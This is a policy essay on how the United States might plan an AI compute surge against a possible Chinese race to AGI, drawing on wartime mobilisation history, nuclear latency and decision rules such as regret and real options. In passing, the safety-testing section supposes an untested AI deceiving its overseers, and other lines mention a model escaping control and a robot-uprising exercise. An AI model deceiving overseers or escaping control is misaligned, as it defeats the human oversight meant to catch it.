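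### The plans that Roosevelt set aside

The United States entered the First World War in 1917 with no plan for converting its civilian factories to war production. When the war ended nineteen months later, the factories were still tooling up, and American troops in Europe had relied on British and French weapons. In 1920 Congress made the assistant secretary of war responsible for planning this conversion, known as industrial mobilisation.

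*Arsenal of Democracy* (Hacker, 2025) describes how the planners listed about 1,200 items that would be hard to obtain in a war, surveyed factories, and asked owners what they would be willing to make. By 1926 they had more than 20,000 voluntary agreements with owners. They issued national plans in 1930, 1933, 1936 and 1939. From 1938 the Army also placed small "educational orders" so that companies could learn to make difficult parts such as fuzes.

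All this cost little, which mattered because Congress had cut the Army to 137,000 men. In *Restoring the Primacy of Army Mobilization Planning*, Devine (2025) credits the Army with spending its scarce money on education, studies and planning. About 1,000 officers passed through its new Industrial College before the United States entered the Second World War.

As the Second World War approached, President Roosevelt set the national mobilization plan aside. Until 1939 the planners had assumed that the country would switch to a war economy on a single "M-Day", under an administrator with sweeping powers. Roosevelt did not want to give anyone that much power, and voters who hoped to stay out of the war would not have accepted an M-Day. The planners had also neglected labour disputes and the needs of allies. Devine adds that the mobilization planners prepared for a defensive war while the Army's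 war planners were studying offensives overseas.

The detailed work was still useful. More than 90% of the Army's wartime weapons and ammunition contracts went to firms the planners had surveyed. Army officials estimated that their studies of production had saved at least three months, and the gun maker Winchester thought an educational order had saved it a year on the M1 rifle. The officers involved also knew how to draw up new plans.

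The planners had expected mobilisation to take 18 months, but munitions production did not peak until 1943 and 1944, at least two and a half years after the Army began its large munitions programme in June 1940. Mobilisation would probably have taken longer without two unplanned advantages. British and French orders had already enlarged American aircraft factories, and the Depression had left much of American industry idle.

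### Britain's Ten Year Rule

In August 1919 the British War Cabinet told the armed forces to budget on the assumption that the Empire would fight no great war for ten years. In 1928, at the urging of Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, the government made the ten years restart every day. Ministers would have had to reconsider the assumption when a fixed period expired, but now it stayed in force until the government cancelled it in 1932, after Japanese attacks on Manchuria and Shanghai.

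Cancelling the rule did not restore what the armed forces had lost. Gibbs's official history, *Grand Strategy*, dates the first report on their deficiencies to between November 1933 and February 1934, and The Political Quarterly notes that the government then delayed investing in rearmament. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*, spending on the services rose from £113.9 million in 1934–35 to £382.5 million in 1938–39, part of the largest peacetime increase in British history.

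Historians disagree about how much of the damage the rule caused. John Ferris argued that it had little effect before 1924, and Bell (2010), in *Winston Churchill and the Ten-Year Rule*, considers its impact minimal. The Treasury was short of money and would probably have cut the armed forces even without the rule.

Britain's Ten Year Rule, which assumed there would be no major war for ten years, was a fairly accurate forecast. Britain went to war in September 1939, so the assumption was correct whenever it was made before September 1929. The government's mistake was to let factories and skills decline without asking how long it would take to rebuild them. An American planner who correctly judged that China was not racing in AI could make the same mistake.

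### Reconstitution after the Cold War

On 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush outlined a new defence strategy. The United States would keep enough forces for regional wars and rebuild the rest if a global threat returned. Officials called this rebuilding "reconstitution". Tritten (1994), in *Let's Put "War" Back Into Warfighting*, explains that reconstitution meant creating new factories and forces almost from the ground up, whereas mobilisation meant getting more out of existing factories and reserve units.

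The Air & Space Forces Association's *The New Defense Strategy* (1991) pointed out that the strategy depended on the assumptions that warning would come early enough and that reconstitution would work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that industry would need 6 to 24 months to begin delivering critical items in a crisis. They expected that by the end of 1997, restoring a closed production line to its 1990 output would take two to four years. The Pentagon already depended on a single supplier for some products, including optic coatings and titanium extrusions.

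Those delays looked tolerable because the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs expected eight to ten years of warning. Tritten, who worked for the Navy, replied that warning time is not the same as response time. Democracies put off decisions when the evidence is ambiguous, deny that anything has changed, or even suppress unwelcome findings.

Nobody tested the reconstitution strategy. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, no comparable rival emerged in the next few years, and the Clinton administration dropped the strategy, partly because it competed for money with existing forces. Surge capacity is easy to cut because nobody notices its absence until a crisis. It can also go out of date. McNellis (1993), in *Between War*, warned that preserved weapons and tools would be expensive and might be useless in the next war, and preferred to keep up research and make civilian industry more flexible.

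### Nuclear latency

A country has nuclear latency if it could build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly but has not done so. Japan is the usual example. It has tonnes of separated plutonium, skilled engineers and its own space rockets, so it could probably build a bomb much faster than most countries. International inspectors check its nuclear material, which helps convince other countries that it has not started.

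In a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits meant to keep it at least a year away from having enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later reduced that time to weeks or less. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a weapon, but in June Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Being able to build a weapon quickly can therefore provoke an attack from a rival that plans against capabilities.

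The comparison with AI is imperfect. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is suitable for a power station or a bomb, but a data centre can serve customers one month and train a frontier model the next. In addition, American companies are already trying to build AGI, so an American surge would concentrate and speed up that work.

### What an AI surge would need

The times in the table are rough estimates for a government that has prepared nothing. Queues for scarce equipment could make them longer.

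| Part of the surge | Time needed | What the government could prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Chips already in use | Weeks to months | Contracts that let it call on particular clusters |
| New chips | About six months to make; four years or more for a new factory | Advance orders and a small stockpile |
| Data centres | Four months in a suitable building; often two years or more otherwise | Empty buildings with cooling installed |
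| Power | Often several years | Grid connections, turbines and transformers |
| Staff | Months for security clearance; years for training | A reserve of cleared experts |
| Security for model weights | Probably years against the best foreign spies | Secure sites, tested before the crisis |
| Safety testing | Weeks to months for each model | Test sets, trained testers and agreed limits |
| Legal authority | Days under existing law; months or years for a new one | Draft orders and bills |

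In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI got its first 100,000-chip cluster working in Memphis in 122 days, by its own account. It used an empty factory and brought in gas turbines because the grid could not yet supply enough power. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC took much longer with its first Arizona factory, which it announced in May 2020 and which began volume production in late 2024. A plan that relies on existing chips and buildings could therefore work within months, while one that needs new chip factories belongs with reconstitution.

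Power may be the hardest resource to obtain quickly. *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025) cites an estimate that the United States will be 64 gigawatts short by 2030. A million 700-watt chips need 1.4 gigawatts, so the missing power would run about 46 million of them. A government could reserve grid connections and store transformers, which keep their value for years.

Chips are poorly suited to stockpiling. If the performance a dollar buys doubles every two years, a chip bought today will, in four years, do only a quarter as much work for its price as a new one. Waiting to buy chips until a crisis is also risky. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* warns about American reliance on Taiwan, and a confrontation with China could cut off Taiwanese chips just when more were needed for a surge.

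Extra funding cannot quickly produce experienced researchers or a well-tested security system. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, suggests setting up a reserve corps of AI experts, which the Defense Production Act already provides for. But the government pays much less than AI companies, and a reservist from a leading laboratory may already be working on the project the government wants to speed up. Security also becomes more important in a surge, because a single project that gathers the best people and chips becomes the most valuable target for theft.

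### Taking chips from other users

Private companies own most American AI chips and already use them heavily, so a surge would mostly mean moving chips from one use to another. If American firms control 70% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, they have about 14 million. A tenth of that is 1.4 million, nearly the lowest estimate for all of China. Those chips could in theory finish the training run in the earlier example in about 103 days, but they would be spread over many sites, and companies that had never shared their software would have to make it work together.

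Reassigning AI chips in a mobilization would take them from paying customers, other research and perhaps the armed forces' own suppliers. In 1940, by contrast, American steel mills could expand production without taking much from anyone, because they had been producing less than half as much as in 1929.

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet offers a model for securing chips in an emergency. Airlines promise aircraft to the Pentagon for emergencies and receive government business in return. The Pentagon called on them for the Gulf War in 1990 and for the evacuation of Afghanistan in 2021. Cloud companies could promise to provide a set number of chips at two weeks' notice, and the government could hold drills to check that they could deliver. The government would have to pay enough to cover the companies' losses, or they would have reason to resist when called on.

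The government's legal power to compel companies is less certain. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before others. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, and finance new production. Section 705 lets the government demand information from companies, and Marsh would use it to find out who owns AI chips, how many they own and where the chips are. President Biden's 2023 executive order invoked the act to make developers report large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

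It is unclear whether the Defense Production Act would let a president take chips from several companies and give them to one laboratory. Marsh mentions a new law that would explicitly allow the government to pool compute, which suggests that existing powers may not be enough. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it, so a surge plan that depends on it could lose its legal basis.

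### What the proposals would prepare

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed that Congress immediately fund a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which would require suppliers to fill those orders first.

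Starting immediately would help with power plants and chip factories, which take too long to build in a crisis. But the government would commit itself before it knew whether China was racing, and might find it hard to stop. The original Manhattan Project continued after the Allies learned that Germany had no bomb. If the United States raced openly, it would also give China a strong reason to race.

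Beall, who has worked on AI at the Pentagon, thinks a "Manhattan-scale project" may become necessary if AGI threatens the constitutional order or gives someone too much power, and he wants the government to have the option ready. He would also seek a treaty with China. His trigger for the project is hard to use in a plan, since officials could argue for months about whether a company's AI had begun to threaten the constitutional order.

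In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) urge officials to prepare for the policy choices that AGI could force on them and to take practical steps now, though they do not ask the government to treat the worst outcome as certain. They argue that leaders saw many of the trends behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab revolts and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest outcomes. In a RAND exercise about a robot uprising, described by Predd and colleagues, participants prioritized fast analysis of AI and cyber attacks, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan.

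Planning for the worst case is difficult because there is more than one. The United States might want to speed up its AI research if China were about to get AGI first, but would want to stop if an American model were escaping control. A government can write plans for both, but it cannot buy everything both would need, so it still has to judge which danger is more likely and which would do more harm.

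*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes preparing to survive the transition to AGI, whoever gets there first, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. The preparations include making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy draws on the Cold War, when weapons such as submarine-based missiles could survive a surprise attack, so neither superpower had to fire at the first alarm. Similarly, a country that could withstand a rival's AGI would have less reason to race at the first sign of one.

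This proposal depends least on knowing China's intentions. RAND researchers similarly argue that resilience hedges against several uncertainties in AI competition, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes resilience and mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. The proposal's weak point is that it assumes defences can keep up. If a rival's superintelligence could invent new kinds of attack within weeks, the United States might need an equally capable AI to stop them, and would have to rejoin the race to build one.

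### Whether a surge would be too late

In the earlier example, analysts and leaders used seven of the twelve months before China reached a dangerous level of AI, leaving five. In that time a well-prepared government could move chips, fill an empty building and call up cleared staff. It could not build a chip factory, and probably could not add much electric power or protect the project from the best foreign spies. A surge would be too late unless the government had finished the slow parts in advance.

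A mobilisation plan would fail if leaders waited for certainty, as Tritten thought they would. One remedy may be to start gradually, as the United States did before 1941 with foreign orders and early funding, without waiting for M-Day, the official start of mobilisation. The first stage of a modern plan could be a warning to cloud companies to get ready.

More chips might not help if China's lead came from a better algorithm. The United States would then need researchers who could reproduce the discovery, and could lose months by moving them to a new site and making them apply for clearances.

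### How it would look from Beijing

Chinese analysts could easily mistake surge preparations for a race, whatever assurances the United States gave. Marsh is wary of laws to pool compute and of better means to sabotage foreign data centres, because both could make the security dilemma worse. These measures might also push China towards a deal by making a race less attractive, so it is uncertain whether they would help or harm.

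Keeping a reserve secret would not solve the problem, because a rival cannot be deterred by a reserve it doesn't know about. Tritten thought reconstitution would deter a rival only if the rival believed that the United States could rebuild in time. A secret reserve would also probably look worse to China than a public one if China discovered it.

The government can reduce the danger by choosing what to prepare first. It could start with protected power grids, trained safety testers and secure model weights, which would be useful even if the country never raced, and leave until later an empty data centre for a million chips, which would be useful mainly if it did. Marsh also wants to prepare for slowing down, by creating a registry of AI chips and developing equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Fitting the equipment would take a few thousand trained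 installers and auditors. If the United States trained them now, it could carry out an agreement with China sooner, and China would have a little more reason to believe that the United States wanted one.

### What happens to safety testing

A surge would increase the pressure to cut safety tests. Suppose testing a model takes 90 days, however many chips trained it. With the 200,000 chips in the earlier example, training takes 723 days and testing is 11% of the total time. With a million chips, training takes 145 days and testing is 38%. An official who wanted a faster schedule would naturally consider shortening the tests, especially since they come last and any earlier delay cuts into the time left for them.

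Hacker lists simpler contracts and waived regulations among the ways the United States sped up mobilisation for the Second World War. Waiving a rule about working hours in a shell factory has drawbacks, but the managers still know what a shell does. If the government waived safety tests on a new AI, it might not find out that the system was deceiving it or helping an attacker until the system was in use.

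A surge plan could protect the tests by specifying them in advance, reserving chips and staff for them, and giving someone outside the project the power to hold back a model. Testers could also start on partly trained versions, which would save time without skipping any tests. A president could still overrule the testers in a crisis, but would have to do it openly and would know which tests the model had not passed.

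## Choosing a policy without knowing the rival's aims

A government has to decide how much to spend on monitoring, surge capacity and protected power grids before it knows whether China will try to reach AGI first. Economists and policy analysts have several rules for making such choices. Two planners who agree on all the facts can still choose different policies if they use different rules.

### Three policies compared

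Suppose the United States has three possible policies. In an all-out race, the government pools chips and researchers to reach AGI as fast as it can. Under a hedge, American companies continue their frontier research while the government watches China and pays for surge capacity. Under an applications-first policy, the country puts most of its money and chips into using existing AI and accepts that someone else may reach the frontier before it. The scores in the table are invented for illustration, and a higher score means a better outcome for the United States.

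| Policy | China is racing | China is not racing | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-out race | 70 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Hedge | 60 | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| Applications first | 10 | 90 | 10 | 60 |

The all-out race scores only 40 if China is not racing, because the United States has needlessly hurried its safety work and taken chips from other users. The applications-first policy scores 10 if China is racing, because China may reach AGI while Americans are improving their factories.

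A planner who followed the strict version of the maxim would look only at the column in which China is racing, and would choose the all-out race. A planner who was sure China was not racing would choose applications first. The hedge is never the best policy if the planner knows whether China is racing, but it does fairly well in both cases.

**Expected value.** A planner who can put a probability on a Chinese race can weight each payoff by how likely it is:

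expected value = *p* × payoff if China is racing + (1 − *p*) × payoff if it is not

If *p* is 30%, the expected value is 70.5 for the hedge, 66 for applications first and 49 for the all-out race. The hedge has the highest expected value whenever *p* is between about 23% and 78%, so two planners who estimated *p* at 30% and 70% would have no reason to disagree about the policy.

The planner should use the probability that the rival will race at any point while the policy is hard to change. In an earlier example, evidence about China's use of its chips lowered the probability that it was racing to 7%, but this rose to 32% over three years because a non-racer might change its mind. The applications-first policy is better at 7%, but the hedge is better at 32%.

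**Best worst case.** A planner who doesn't trust any probability can choose the policy whose worst payoff is highest. In the table this is the hedge, with 60. But the result depends on how bad a Chinese race would be in itself. Suppose it would make the United States 50 points worse off under every policy. The payoffs in that column become 20, 10 and −40, and the all-out race now has the best worst case, with 20. The planner is again looking only at the column in which China is racing, and would be even if the chance of a race were one in a thousand. The range from 23% to 78% stays the same, because all three policies lose the same 50 points.

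Under the **least maximum regret** rule, a planner chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what a policy yields in a given future and what the best policy for that future would have yielded. If China is racing, the hedge yields 60 when the all-out race would have yielded 70, so the hedge's regret is 10. If China is not racing, the hedge's regret is 15. Its largest regret is therefore 15, compared with 50 for the all-out race and 60 for applications first, so the planner chooses the hedge.

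*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) traces this rule to the statistician L. J. Savage, who offered it as a rule of thumb for groups that are vague about probabilities. It also lists faults in the rule, including that it can give too much weight to unlikely disasters and that people can manipulate the result by misstating their views.

Adding a policy that the planner rejects can also change which policy the planner chooses. Suppose an official proposes sabotaging Chinese data centres, and the planner scores this at 120 if China is racing and 0 if it is not. The planner rejects sabotage because its largest regret is 90. But the best possible payoff against a racing China is now 120, which raises the hedge's regret in that case to 60. The planner therefore switches from the hedge to the all-out race, whose largest regret is 50, even though the payoffs of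 both policies are the same as before.

### If catching up becomes impossible

The hedge scores 60 against a racing China only if the United States can still catch up after it discovers the race. If China's AI is already improving itself too fast for that, the hedge's score falls to, say, 15.

The hedge now never has the highest expected value. Applications first is best if the chance of a Chinese race is below about 45%, and the all-out race is best above that. Compared with applications first, the hedge scores 15 points lower if China is not racing and only 5 points higher if it is.

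The three rules also no longer lead to the same policy. At a 30% chance of a Chinese race, the applications-first policy has the highest expected value, 66 compared with 49 for the all-out race. But the all-out race has the best worst case, 40, and the lowest maximum regret, 50. When the hedge worked, it was the best policy under all three rules at 30%. Without it, the planner has to choose between the rules.

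Good intelligence also becomes more valuable when catching up is impossible. At the same 30%, a planner who could find out for certain whether China was racing would expect to score 84, because the United States could always choose the right policy. That is 13.5 points better than the original hedge, and 18 points better than the best choice available without that knowledge once the United States can't catch up.

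### RAND's method

The RAND Corporation developed robust decision-making for problems in which analysts don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely different futures are, or which outcomes are best. Lempert, Popper and Bankes call this "deep uncertainty". Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, warns that relying on predictions in such cases can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. The method looks for a policy that does acceptably well across many futures. In outline, it works like this:

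1. Analysts list the actions available now, the uncertainties nobody controls, the ways of measuring success, and the relationships that might connect them.
2. A computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios, each of which combines one policy with one possible future.
3. The analysts calculate each policy's regret in each future, using the values of everyone with a say in the decision, and look for a policy whose regret is usually small.
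4. They search for futures in which that policy fails, and revise it to cope with them.
5. They repeat the search and show the decision-makers which weaknesses remain.

Lempert and colleagues tried the method on sustainable economic development over the 21st century, with RAND experts standing in for people on different sides of the debate. They found that no fixed policy, including "Crash Effort", was robust. They settled on an adaptive policy called "Safety Valve", then looked for the futures in which it did worst.

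The planner first lists possible futures and judges their likelihood only later. Lempert and colleagues think it is safer to include a few impossible futures than to leave out one that turns out to matter. The planner then narrows the list to the futures in which the favoured policy fails, and has to judge the likelihood of only those. The result is therefore more than the kind of bare list that Sherman Kent rejected.

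In the American example, the hedge fails if China is racing and catching up is impossible. Assuming China is racing, the planner can then ask how likely it would have to be that catching up is impossible before another policy became better than the hedge.

| Chance that China is racing | The hedge is best if the chance that catching up is impossible is below | Best policy above that |
|---|---|---|
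| 30% | 33% | Applications first |
| 50% | 56% | All-out race |
| 70% | 11% | All-out race |

A planner who doubts the hedge should therefore move towards applications if they think China is fairly unlikely to race, and towards racing if they think it is likely to. A real analysis would include many more uncertainties, such as how China would react and whether anyone could control the AI.

### Paying to decide later

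A hedge is partly a way to gain time. Economists who study investment call this a real option, which means paying now for the right to make a larger investment later, once more is known. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* bases its theory of business investment on the facts that companies cannot recover most of what they invest and do not know the future.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a company that can spend $800 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, but from next year its price will be either $150 or $50, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 on average after the cost of the factory. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. The company gives up a year's sales by waiting, but it avoids building a factory that loses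 money if the price falls.

Acting at once is sometimes better than waiting. In Pindyck's example, a company should build immediately if the factory costs less than $642. He adds that waiting is worth less when delay is costly, such as when a competitor may enter a market with room for only one firm. The company should build now if a competitor has more than about a 22% chance of taking the whole market during the year.

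Suppose the United States can commit to a full AGI programme now for 60, or prepare for one for 10 and pay another 70 if it turns out to need it. Using the option costs 80 in total, because a hurried programme is more expensive. Its expected cost is

10 + 70 × chance of use

At a 30% chance of use, the option's expected cost is 31, about half the cost of committing now. At a 90% chance, it is 73. The option is cheaper than committing now if the chance of use is below about 71%.

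This assumes that the signal to start comes in time. Suppose a late signal would mean a loss of 500, because China would already have an unbeatable lead. At a 30% chance of needing the programme, the option then has the lower expected loss only if the signal comes in time in at least 78% of the cases where it matters. With so large a possible loss, even a small chance of a race can justify some preparation. If signals were perfectly reliable, spending 10 on the option would be better than doing nothing once the chance of needing it passed about 2%.

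*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) found that, under reasonable assumptions, a company should wait to invest in a project until its benefits are twice its cost. A government shouldn't apply that figure directly to AGI, where delay could do far more harm than a few lost sales.

How easily a decision can be reversed also matters. Pindyck's example of an irreversible investment is a steel plant, which can only make steel. An AI data centre is more flexible, because it can serve paying customers if the government never needs it for a race. A public announcement that the United States is racing would be harder to undo, since China might already have responded. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for the announcement than for the data centre.

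### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who used to build AI systems for the US government, proposed a broader framework in their 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, republished by Kritik Bakış. They ask whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or level off for a long time with uneven abilities, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Two answers to each question make eight possible worlds.

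Each row of the table keeps the first two answers fixed and changes only the answer about China.

| World | If China is racing | If China is not racing |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | Consider a new Manhattan Project; seek mutual restraint with China | No emergency mobilisation; more room to slow down for safety |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | Race defensively; strengthen cyber, biological and military defences | Stronger case for holding back; invest in robotics and spread American systems |
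| Limited AI, hard to copy | Fund research and industry steadily; spread American systems quickly | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity; choose carefully which systems to spread |
| Limited AI, easy to copy | Innovate at least as fast as China; make AI exports central to foreign policy | Spend less public money on the frontier; still compete to spread American systems |

Whether China is racing matters most if superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, because the decision to mobilise the country then depends on it. It matters least if AI is limited and easy to copy, because the United States would compete to spread its systems either way. In all four rows, the United States has more reason to spend on the frontier if China is racing and more room for caution if it isn't.

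Some recommendations hardly depend on China's aims. Sullivan and Feldman call for compute, energy, basic research, skilled people, manufacturing and allies in most of the worlds they consider. They also judge export controls mainly by how easily China can copy American breakthroughs and what makes copying easy or hard.

They advise officials to choose the most likely world as a base case, test each policy against it, and then guard against the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, even unlikely ones. Officials should also identify which policies work in several worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do harm if the base case were wrong. The government would keep a plan ready for each world, and intelligence agencies would watch for signs of a shift from one to another.

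This is a useful way to find out what people disagree about. Someone who wants a Manhattan Project and someone who wants more AI in hospitals may disagree about superintelligence but not about China. But Sullivan and Feldman leave the choice of base case to policymakers and give no rule for judging a policy that works in six worlds and fails badly in a seventh. A planner still needs one of the decision rules for that.

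The three answers also affect one another. Suppose a planner puts the chance of superintelligence at 50%, the chance that breakthroughs are hard to copy at 50%, and the chance that China is racing at 30%. If these were independent, the most dangerous world, where all three hold, would have a probability of 7.5%. But China has more reason to race if superintelligence is possible. If the chance of a race is 50% with superintelligence and 10% without it, the overall chance is still 30%, but the most dangerous world's probability rises to 12.5%.

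Sullivan and Feldman recognise part of this problem. They write that China's choice will depend on how it judges the pace of progress, and that it would probably start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence first. An official whose base case is that China isn't racing would therefore need a plan for changing policy if it starts.

### How the scores can hide a preference

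Nobody has measured these payoffs, and changing one can affect the choice of policy more than better evidence about China would. Suppose a planner thinks that losing a race to China would be a catastrophe, and so scores applications first at −200 instead of 10 if China is racing. If the hedge still scores 60, it becomes better than applications first once the chance that China is racing passes about 5%, instead of 23%. Two officials might therefore agree, from the same intelligence report, that the chance is 10% and still choose different policies.

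People who agree that a policy should be "robust" may still disagree in the same way about what counts as robust. If an acceptable policy must score at least 50 whatever China does, only the hedge passes, but if the minimum is 35, the all-out race passes too. The official who sets the minimum may therefore largely be choosing the policy. Robustness also suits cautious people. Lempert and colleagues point out that an entrepreneur, or a leader who thinks their nation has been wronged, may prefer a policy that does badly in most futures but brings huge gains in a few.

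They do not claim to remove such judgments, but they want decision-makers to finish the analysis knowing which futures and values their choice treats as unimportant. In the American example, an official who chose applications first would have to say openly that a 10% chance of scoring 10, or −200, was worth accepting.

The scores also leave out the effect of American policy on China, so a fuller analysis would estimate the probability that China races separately for each American policy.

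Another weakness of adaptive plans, which Lempert and colleagues also recognise, is that officials can claim to be keeping their options open when they are only putting off a hard choice. A plan can guard against this by naming in advance the event that would force a decision and the official who would have to make it.

### If AI soon automates AI research

Waiting is worth most when there is plenty of time to learn. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that there might be very little. They wrote it for the AI Futures Project, which had published the scenario "AI 2027". All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without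 AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues' main evidence came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

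In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the group's forecasts then changed little until August. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the group's original scenario, a figure the group later raised to about 75%.

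Others have also shortened their forecasts. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) surveyed reactions in *Quickly, There’s No Time* and noted that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many sceptics remain. A planner can't treat 2027 as settled, but a policy that works only if AGI is ten years away is no longer robust.

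Faster research could leave too little time for a response. In an earlier example, the United States needed 11 months to detect a Chinese attempt, decide on a response and carry it out, while China needed 12 months to reach a dangerous level of AI. If AI made all of China's work 1.7 times as fast, China would need only about seven months. If AI sped up only half the work, because the rest consisted of assembling chips and waiting for training runs, China would need about nine and a half months. The American response would come too late in both cases, unless AI made it faster as well.

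However, METR's estimate was for Anthropic, and Chinese laboratories have weaker models to help with their research. If American progress ran at 1.7 times the historical rate and Chinese progress stayed at the historical rate, the American lead would grow by about eight months' worth of progress every year. Since companies would continue their frontier research under the hedge, short timelines could make an American lead harder to close. But China could undo this through theft. Lifland and colleagues think it could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

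Short timelines also make racing more dangerous. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to make such an AI safe, and want a pause or a much slower pace, followed by an international agreement. If they are right, the all-out race should score much lower than 70 against a racing China. If it scored 30, and catching up were impossible, the United States should race only if the chance that China would race was above about 71%, instead of 45%. An agreement to slow down isn't among the three policies in the table, so a planner who expected AGI soon would need to add it.

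A government that expects AGI within a year or two should therefore take some steps now and hold off on others. It gains nothing by waiting for news about China before protecting model weights, because that work is slow and useful whatever the news is. But it still has reason to wait for better evidence before declaring a race, even if it has only a few months to look.
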